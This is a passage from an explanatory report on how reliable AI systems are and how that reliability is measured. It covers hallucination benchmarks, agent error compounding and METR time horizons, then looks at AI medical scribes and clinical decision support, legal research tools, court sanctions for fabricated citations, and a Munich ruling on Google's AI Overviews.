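When errors are rare, the detector's mistakes also hide part of any improvement. Suppose it catches 80% of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 1% of the faithful ones. If the true hallucination rate halves from 2% to 1%, the rate shown on the leaderboard falls by less than a third, from 2.6% to 1.8%.

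By then many models had nearly the same score at the top of the table, so Vectara made the test harder. It expanded the collection from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 and added longer, more complex texts from fields such as law, medicine and finance, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. Error rates rose, and Voss gives July 2026 figures of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures deserve some caution because they are second-hand and come from the same article that seems to have confused two Gemini models. If they are right, a small and fairly old model stayed closer to its source than a much stronger one. A stronger model may add more background knowledge and conclusions of its own, which would help in many tasks but counts as an error in this one.

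### How harder tests hide progress

Someone who read only the best scores would see the rate for summaries go from 3.0% to 0.7% and then up to 3.3%. An invented example shows how this can happen while every model improves. Suppose that over a year, models halve their error rate on every kind of question:

| Questions | Error rate, first year | Error rate, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% |
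| Medium | 20% | 10% |
| Hard | 60% | 30% |
| Old test (a third of each) | 27% | 14% |
| New test (hard questions only) | 60% | 30% |

If the testers switch to the new test in the second year, the published rate rises from 27% to 30%. The improvement is visible only if they also run the first year's models on the new test or keep using the old one. Artificial Analysis ran earlier models on the new test when it introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, and it attributes the lower scores to the change of questions.

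Tests are now replaced frequently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests their designers expected to stay difficult for years now become too easy for models within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year. Hallucination rates therefore seem stuck partly because researchers discard tests once models do well on them.

Keeping an old test has the opposite drawback, since leaked questions inflate scores. Artificial Analysis checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and private questions. The average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points when version 1.1 came out in October 2026. The public questions were new then, so the same comparison a year later would be more informative.

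### Right more often, supported less often

Another recent comparison covers Google's widely used AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results. The startup Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Google and graded the Overviews. The Decoder reports that 85% were correct in October 2025, when the product used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3, so the error rate fell by 40% in four months.

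Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives a fall from 54% to 40% in the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported. In one case, the system found the right tourism website for a question about a river in North Carolina but named the wrong river. More answers were correct in February, which helped users who trusted every answer, but users who checked the links could fully confirm fewer of them.

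Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection is fair. OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so errors are probably rarer on ordinary searches. Oumi also used its own AI model to judge the answers, and that model makes mistakes. But these problems apply to both rounds, so they cast more doubt on the error rates themselves than on the direction of change.

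The same reasoning undermines a widely quoted estimate. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims multiplies an error rate of about one in ten by some 5 trillion searches a year to get more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA. The true number could be far lower and still be in the millions per day.

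Sims also reports that in Google's internal tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search. If the questions were comparable, search removed about two thirds of the errors.

### How small errors add up in long tasks

A model answering a short question has one chance to be wrong, but an agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps. If the steps are independent and errors aren't corrected, an agent with a 99% success rate per step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

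| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent makes a tenth as many errors per step, it can complete tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would make an agent that usually fails 100-step tasks usually succeed, though the same gain would look trivial on a test of single questions.

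The agent can also reach 99.9% by correcting its own mistakes. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an error in place. This works well in programming, where the agent can find errors by running tests. A report usually has no such test to catch an invented figure, and every later step may build on it.

### Succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

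METR's tests show whether real agents behave like this simple model. METR gives agents software and research tasks, measures each task's length by the time skilled people need for it, and fits a curve relating that length to the agent's chance of success. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The chance of success after *t* minutes would be *e*^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. It falls to 80% when λ*t* = 0.22 and to 50% when λ*t* = 0.69, so the ratio of the two horizons is 0.22/0.69, or 0.32.

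The measured gap is much wider. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success shrink by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. Based on the two horizons, that factor is about two thirds for Opus 4.5. The table compares this curve with a constant failure rate.

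| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 84% | 69% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and better on long ones, probably because tasks of equal length differ greatly in how well they suit the model. Some short tasks require something it cannot do at all, while some long ones consist of work it does easily, with chances to correct mistakes. Its failures therefore depend more on the kind of task than on the steady accumulation of errors that the compounding table describes.

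The ranking of models can change with the success rate required. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

Many uses require a success rate far above 80%. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% would give a time horizon of about seven seconds, but that is not a serious estimate, because METR's tasks cannot measure success rates so close to certainty and the curve may have the wrong shape there. Readers therefore cannot use a published time horizon to judge whether a model is reliable enough for a bank or a hospital.

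### Later time horizons

When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, although the model had not changed. Newer models have much longer horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16 hours.

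In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would drop to half, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Neither problem is large enough to cast doubt on the growth in time horizons since GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes.

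The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimates that METR's stricter measure, the 80% horizon, doubles every 4.2 months. Other estimates from 2026 suggest that the 50% horizon doubles about every four months, so the large gap between the two is not closing quickly. An agent can take on much longer tasks each year and still fail about as often on tasks near the limit of its ability. Users who give each new model harder work may therefore see little change in how often it fails.

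### Getting the same result twice

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. AA-AnalystAgent, a test by Artificial Analysis, has 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents in 14 fields, and each agent answers every question five times. The main score, pass^5, is the share of questions the agent gets right on all five runs. The company chose this measure because an analyst's agent is useful only if people don't have to recheck its answers. It also calculates pass@1, the average success rate of a single run, and pass@5, the share of questions the agent gets right at least once.

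Three invented agents, each with an average success rate of 80%, show how much these scores can differ:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every question | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| Always right on half, 60% chance on the rest | 80% | 54% | 99.5% |
| Always right on 80%, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The agent in the last row is the easiest to work with, because its users can learn which jobs not to give it. The agent in the first row can fail at any job, but it gains the most from a good verifier, because at least one of its five attempts is almost always right. An agent with the same chance of success on every question would need to succeed on about 98% of single runs to reach a pass^5 of 90%.

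Rabanser and colleagues measured low consistency, which suggests that real agents have so far been closer to the top of this table than their users would like. Google's AI Overviews have the same weakness on a smaller scale and can give different answers to identical searches made seconds apart.

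## How reliable is AI in medicine, and what limits it?

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for researchers who test such summaries. Part of that range exists because researchers counted different things. Language models also do very different jobs in medicine. A model that drafts a note from a recorded consultation has nearly everything it needs in the recording, whereas recommending a treatment requires medical knowledge. When a model advises a clinician during a visit, the clinician can reject a mistake but can also ignore a good suggestion.

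### Drafting notes from a consultation

An *ambient scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the unsupported sentences were scattered at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

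The model was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so these rates are out of date, but the study still shows how much errors depend on the instructions. Errors counted as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A revised prompt, which, among other changes, told the model to write "unknown" where the transcript lacked information, cut major hallucinations in 25 notes from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Having the model list the facts before writing the note raised major hallucinations from four to 25.

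Commercial scribes still made such errors in 2026. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three products and audited the resulting 565 notes, most of them from August 2026. One AI model searched the notes for errors and reported 5,898 findings that it rated as at least medium importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each finding, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 surviving findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3%. Fox and colleagues estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors, because separate searches could report the same error more than once. Two doctors, working separately, checked 33 of the surviving findings and upheld 32.

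Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe recorded it as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. Another recorded a definite aspirin allergy when the answer about allergies was inaudible, and the patient had chest pain and might have needed aspirin urgently. None of the products had access to a patient record, which in many clinics would have supplied the name. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

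This 31% and the 35% implied by the older study count different errors, so their similarity doesn't show that three years brought almost no progress. The older figure covers only inventions, however trivial, while the newer one also includes omissions and other mistakes, but only errors that passed a strict review. When Fox and colleagues gave the reviewing models a lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors that passed rose from 9.3% to 79.0% on the same sample. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

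Official tests in Ontario, Canada, found errors in many AI scribes. Of 20 scribes, nine invented clinical information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed important mental-health details in at least one test, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Each product was tested on only a couple of recordings, so these counts don't measure how often such errors occur. The results cover tools in use through summer 2025, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026).

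### What a note leaves out

Omissions are more common than inventions, and each one is less likely to matter. The totals reported by Asgari and colleagues work out as follows:

| Type of error | Per 100 notes | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 19 |
| Omission | 380 | 64 |

Of the hallucinations, 44% were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But there were nine times as many omissions, so they accounted for more than three times as many major errors.

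Reviewers can check any statement in a note by looking for its support in the transcript, but they cannot find omissions by checking citations. They have to read the whole transcript and decide what belonged in the note, which takes judgment because a summary is supposed to leave things out. For the GPT-4 notes, that meant reading 49,590 transcript sentences, nearly four times the number in the notes.

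Software is already good at checking the accuracy of individual statements. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But a note could pass such a check on every line and still omit the diagnosis. One of the three commercial scribes repeatedly left it out. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded only the advice that followed.

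### Answering clinical questions

Recommending a treatment is harder than summarizing a conversation, and the measured error rates are higher. Much of the early research, such as *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), examined general-purpose models instead of finished medical products. A later Stanford study of clinical recommendations found severe errors in as many as 22% of cases, and PPC Land reports that omissions caused most of the harm. Omissions can occur without any false statement, for example when a model recommends a sensible drug but omits an urgent test.

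In 2026, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested models on emergency treatment for stroke. Single models had a mean hallucination rate of 33.6% and a mean omission rate of 38.5%. A system of several AI agents working together lowered these to 20.6% and 24.5%, which is still far too high for an emergency department to use the system without human oversight.

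Fabrication rates can be very low on narrower tasks. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, describes one study that found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from caregivers. With only 60 questions, though, the true rate could be as high as 5%. Nine of the 11 studies did not systematically measure factual errors.

Several features of medicine make these questions hard for a model, and some of them would remain if the model knew every textbook by heart:

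- *Incomplete records.* If nobody asked about allergies, or the answer was inaudible, there is no fact to look up. The right entry is "unknown", but the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited often supplied a specific answer instead.
- *Rare conditions.* Few documents describe them, so models learn them poorly, and tests seldom include them. A random sample of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of containing nobody with a condition that affects one person in 10,000. A low average error rate therefore says little about such patients.
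- *Changing and conflicting guidelines.* A recommendation can be right in one country and wrong in another, or right until a committee revises it. Search helps a model find the current guideline, but even the best system with web search in the HalluHard test failed to support 29% of its claims about medical guidelines. When two valid guidelines disagree, a citation to either one looks equally sound.

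### When the question contains a false detail

Medical records contain mistakes, including those that scribes introduce, so a model sometimes needs to question what it reads. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short case descriptions, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. After physicians checked the cases, the researchers counted how often several models accepted the made-up detail and elaborated on it.

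Models made this error in up to 82% of cases, according to the review of Alzheimer's research. A prompt designed to prevent the error made it less frequent but did not eliminate it. Omar and colleagues also found that changing the temperature did not significantly improve results, which is expected if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

The researchers planted an error in every case, so the 82% figure does not mean that 82% of medical answers are false. It also describes models from 2025 or earlier. In later tests of medical misinformation, larger models were usually less susceptible. Software can also catch made-up names relatively easily, for example by looking up whether a laboratory test exists. A wrong diagnosis copied from an old note is much harder to detect because the condition it names is real.

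### Advice during live care

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what a clinician enters in the patient's record and flags possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study conducted with OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

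A later randomized trial did not show that AI Consult benefits patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The tool used GPT-4o, with instructions to follow Kenya's national guidelines. Among 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

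Experts rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with AI Consult as better. This agrees with the 2025 study and suggests that the tool improved decisions without measurably changing patients' outcomes over two weeks. Most primary-care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a difference in outcomes is hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

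Averages of this kind can also hide rare but important events. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, and said she would have missed it on any other day. A few such cases, or a few cases of serious harm, would barely change the trial's result. Reviewers attributed no harm in the trial to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

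### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Vendors and health authorities often answer concerns about AI errors by noting that a clinician reviews everything. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts, its most serious warnings. They rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

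The experts considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Only 82 alerts had received a neutral or unfavorable rating, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that the experts thought safe. Clinicians therefore probably erred more often by disregarding good advice than by accepting bad advice. This is reassuring for those worried about blind trust in AI, but it also means that improving the model might help patients less than persuading clinicians to act on its correct advice.

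Reviewing an AI scribe's note is a different task, because the clinician will sign the text unless something looks wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians at a Californian health system who used a scribe for two months in 2024. The physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. On average, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. These figures don't measure how many errors the physicians missed, since many of the unchanged notes may have needed no correction.

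Clinicians may also be too ready to agree with a reviewer. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the two doctors saw 46 possible errors, including 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected, and judged 45 of the 46 genuine. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether nearly all the errors were real or doctors tend to accept whatever someone flags. A better test would plant known errors in draft notes and count how many the doctors corrected before signing. Neither study did this, so the share of scribe errors that clinicians miss is still unknown.

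### How many serious errors might reach the record?

A clinic can estimate its yearly number of uncorrected serious errors by multiplying four quantities:

notes per year × share with an error × share of those that are serious × share that reviewers miss

The first three numbers come from the Californian pilot, which produced 7,545 notes in two months, a rate of about 45,000 a year. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found at least one problem in 114 (32%). In 19 of those 114 (17%), they rated a problem's potential harm at 4 or 5 out of 5. Examples include a wrong dose in the treatment plan and a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At these rates, the scribe would produce about 2,400 drafts a year with a serious error.

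Nobody measured the share that reviewers miss, so the table uses three assumed values. The middle one, 14.9%, is the share of notes that physicians left unedited.

| Share of serious errors missed | Notes per year with an uncorrected serious error |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 120 |
| 14.9% | about 360 |
| 50% | about 1,200 |

The unedited share could be too high, because physicians are more likely to edit a note that contains a serious mistake. It could also be too low, because a physician may correct a note's wording and overlook a wrong dose. With only 19 serious cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 3% to 8% for the true share of such drafts. Taylor and colleagues also relied on volunteers who rated their own notes, so the count omits any mistakes the physicians missed.

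"Serious" here means that an error could cause harm if nobody corrected it. Many such errors would still hurt no one, because the patient knows the right dose or a pharmacist notices the wrong one. Halving any of the four quantities halves the result, so a clinic that can't improve its scribe could gain just as much from better review.

### Are clinicians more reliable?

Asgari and colleagues suggest that hallucinations and omissions may be intrinsic to current language models. The general proofs discussed earlier do not establish how often a medical model must err, and the study's own results show that the error rate can change considerably. Its best set-up for structured notes produced three hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. Some error is unavoidable in medicine, since neither an AI scribe nor a human doctor can record a symptom that the patient never mentions.

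Optimists therefore compare AI with clinicians instead of with perfection. Earlier research found an average of one error and four omissions in human-written notes, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups did better. However, part of their comparison counts only the AI's major errors but human errors of every kind. When minor omissions are included, their two best set-ups left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note. That is still fewer than four, but the human omissions were counted by different reviewers, who may have applied a different standard.

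Studies that compared AI and human notes on the same visits have been less favorable to AI. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, evaluated a company's own scribe and found its notes comparable in overall quality to physicians' notes. But raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes, against 20% of the physicians' notes. In a larger comparison from April 2026, the AI notes were consistently worse, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The Hospitalist reports that 11 AI scribes scored below human note-takers in all ten areas rated, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination, and that noise and masks widened the gap.

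Even these comparisons are not entirely fair. The 20% for physicians probably includes some true statements, because doctors can write down things that are not in the recording, such as what they saw in the room or remember from an earlier visit. People who know researchers will grade their notes may also take more care than a doctor at the end of a long clinic.

Raters are also a source of error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same notes had a correlation of only 0.07. The 2026 comparison adapted its scale from the one used for those ratings. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a 2026 study from Nigeria, clinicians rated health workers' answers as safer when the workers had help from a GPT model, but the raters agreed only moderately about what was safe. A small difference between AI and human scores therefore means little,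 though a gap in all ten areas is harder to dismiss.

A fair comparison would give both sides the same patients and information, keep raters from knowing who wrote what, and weigh errors by the harm they could do. It would also test AI as the clinic intends to use it. For an AI scribe, that means comparing notes that clinicians have corrected and signed with notes they wrote themselves, in the time they normally have. The Kenyan trial did this for decision support by comparing clinicians with and without AI.

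Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to review the answer. They may also describe their symptoms badly or leave out an important one, so a model that does well on complete case descriptions can still give them poor advice. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which discusses a randomized study of the general public published in 2026, advises patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care.

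### Rules that depend on review

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition makes sense if they have the time and knowledge to carry out the review. It offers less protection against omissions, because the stated basis for a recommendation may be sound even when the model has left out a more urgent recommendation.

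The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province selects and buys AI. The C.D. Howe Institute says the report's recommendations focus on stricter procurement, and argues that accuracy needs regular evaluation because the tools keep changing.

Regular evaluation also requires knowing which version of a product is in use. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes they tested and had to identify them by date. A hospital without version numbers could test a scribe in March and be unable to tell whether it was still using the same software in June.

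## How reliable is AI in law, and what limits it?

A lawyer who files a document with a court is responsible for its contents, much as a clinician is responsible for a signed note. The opposing side also has an incentive to find mistakes in the filing. Judges often describe AI errors in published decisions, which creates a public record, though errors that are hard to spot are less likely to appear in it.

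### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

Lawyers support their arguments with *authorities*, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. If a model invents a decision, anyone with a legal database can find that out by looking it up. A model can also cite a real decision for something the court never decided. To catch that, someone has to read the decision, separate the *holding* (what the court decided) from the arguments it only described, and check whether a later court overruled it.

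Westlaw's AI research tool misstated the holding of *Robers v. United States*. Its answer was that the Supreme Court treated a lender's receipt of collateral as the return of part of the loan money, but the court held the opposite. The case is real, so checking only that it exists would not have caught the error.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors documented in court cases. Fabricated citations made up 53% of them, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, because an opponent can expose an invented case in minutes but may need hours to show that a filing misreads a real one.

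### The Stanford test of commercial tools

Legal research companies claimed early on that retrieval had largely solved hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims on three products.

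The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 had answers that varied by jurisdiction or had changed over time. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They entered each question by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves.

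An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
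| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but seldom gave a complete answer. It searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, not court decisions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which partly explains its high hallucination rate. The grading also involved judgment. When another grader independently labelled a sample of 48 answers, the two sets of labels matched 85.4% of the time.

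The dispute with the companies was partly about access. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test the Westlaw tool and allowed it only after the first results, which covered its other product, came out. The two sides also meant different things by "hallucination". When LexisNexis released a second version of its tool, it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. A link to a real but irrelevant case meets that standard. For example, when asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI supplied a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet the standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

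The narrower promise still has some value, since invented cases are the errors that most often embarrass lawyers in court. But it covers only the links, and most of what a lawyer needs to know is in the text around them.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17–33% as the rate at which legal research tools hallucinate, citing the study's 2025 journal version. Those figures are for products from spring 2024, and the Westlaw tool appears to have used GPT-4, so they are too old to show how often current products err. The models in the HalluHard test did no better on legal questions, even with web search, but that test used different questions and grading.

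Court records confirm that specialized tools still make mistakes, but don't show how often. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by a US appeals court in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, according to the legal data vendor Vaquill. The Stanford study also tested the tools without lawyers checking the output, so it can't show how many of the errors a careful lawyer would catch.

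### The record of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the main public list of court decisions about hallucinated material. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He leaves out false citations that no court has discussed. The total has grown quickly:

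| Date | Cases worldwide | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 23 January 2026 | 912 | 3.3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first figure comes from Willison (2025), the June figure from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the October figure from Vaquill. The January date is the date of the newest decision then on the list. The list was growing faster in 2026 than in 2025, but the pace barely changed during 2026. Some additions are older decisions that Charlotin found later, so the pace also depends on how hard people look.

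Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were American. Secondary reports have put the American count at 1,598 by June 2026, but that must be the worldwide total, because the American count was still lower four months later. In April, Charlotin told the US broadcaster NPR that 800 of more than 1,300 cases came from US courts, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*.

Vaquill counted more American cases of these mistakes involving people who represented themselves (885) than lawyers (587). Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so it's no surprise that they depend on free or cheap AI tools.

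Counts for one country can differ a lot too. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales during 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). That search also covered other problems with AI, such as a police officer asking Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

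### Why the count can rise while models improve

The number of recorded cases is the product of four quantities:

filings drafted with AI × share containing a false authority × share of those that the author fails to catch × share of the remainder that a court notices and records

The following numbers are invented. In the later year, six times as many filings involve AI, but the models make 60% fewer errors per filing. Courts are also twice as likely to notice an error. In the last column, authors also check their work better.

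| | Earlier year | Later year | Later year, better checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 50,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Contain a false authority | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Author fails to catch it | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| **False filings that reach a court** | **1,000** | **2,400** | **1,200** |
| Court notices and records it | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Recorded cases** | **200** | **960** | **480** |

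Recorded cases nearly quintuple even though the models have become much more accurate. A factor of two in that growth comes from courts paying more attention, which is an improvement. With better checking, recorded cases still more than double, but false filings that reach a court rise by only a fifth.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real courts, so Charlotin's list can't show whether legal AI is getting better or worse. It shows only that false authorities regularly reach courts and that courts notice some of them.

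### What courts do about it

The best-known American case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in June 2023. Two lawyers were opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. They used ChatGPT for research because their firm's database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers who had cited them stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

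Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". So the penalty was mostly for what the lawyers did after someone challenged the citations.

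Later courts have reasoned similarly. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), an appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that cost the lawyers' side more than $110,000, the court described a corrected filing as a cover-up because it deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. Amounts that large are rare. Among the 158 American cases involving lawyers in which Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, and some of those sums were the other side's legal fees.

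Judges can make the same mistake. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a case about teaching in Mississippi away from a district judge whose temporary order cited a decision and people that did not exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A law clerk had drafted the order with a generative AI tool. Such errors are especially worrying because lawyers can cite a judge's order as authority.

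### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Sanctions punish the person who relied on a false statement, but in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court held Google responsible for false statements in two of its AI Overviews. Someone had searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The Overviews answered "yes" and described subscription traps, unexpected invoices and frequent name changes, because they had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies.

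Under earlier German rulings, a search engine that just lists other people's pages does not have to act until someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, because they are Google's own statements. They reword and reorder the results, and in this case they included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The article listed as the first source did not mention the publishers.

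Google argued that users can follow the links and know they should not trust AI blindly. The court replied that someone can be liable for a statement even if readers can disprove it, and that the Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It added that not holding Google liable would leave a gap in protection, because the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages over claims those pages never made.

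The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages. It did not decide whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had already complained.

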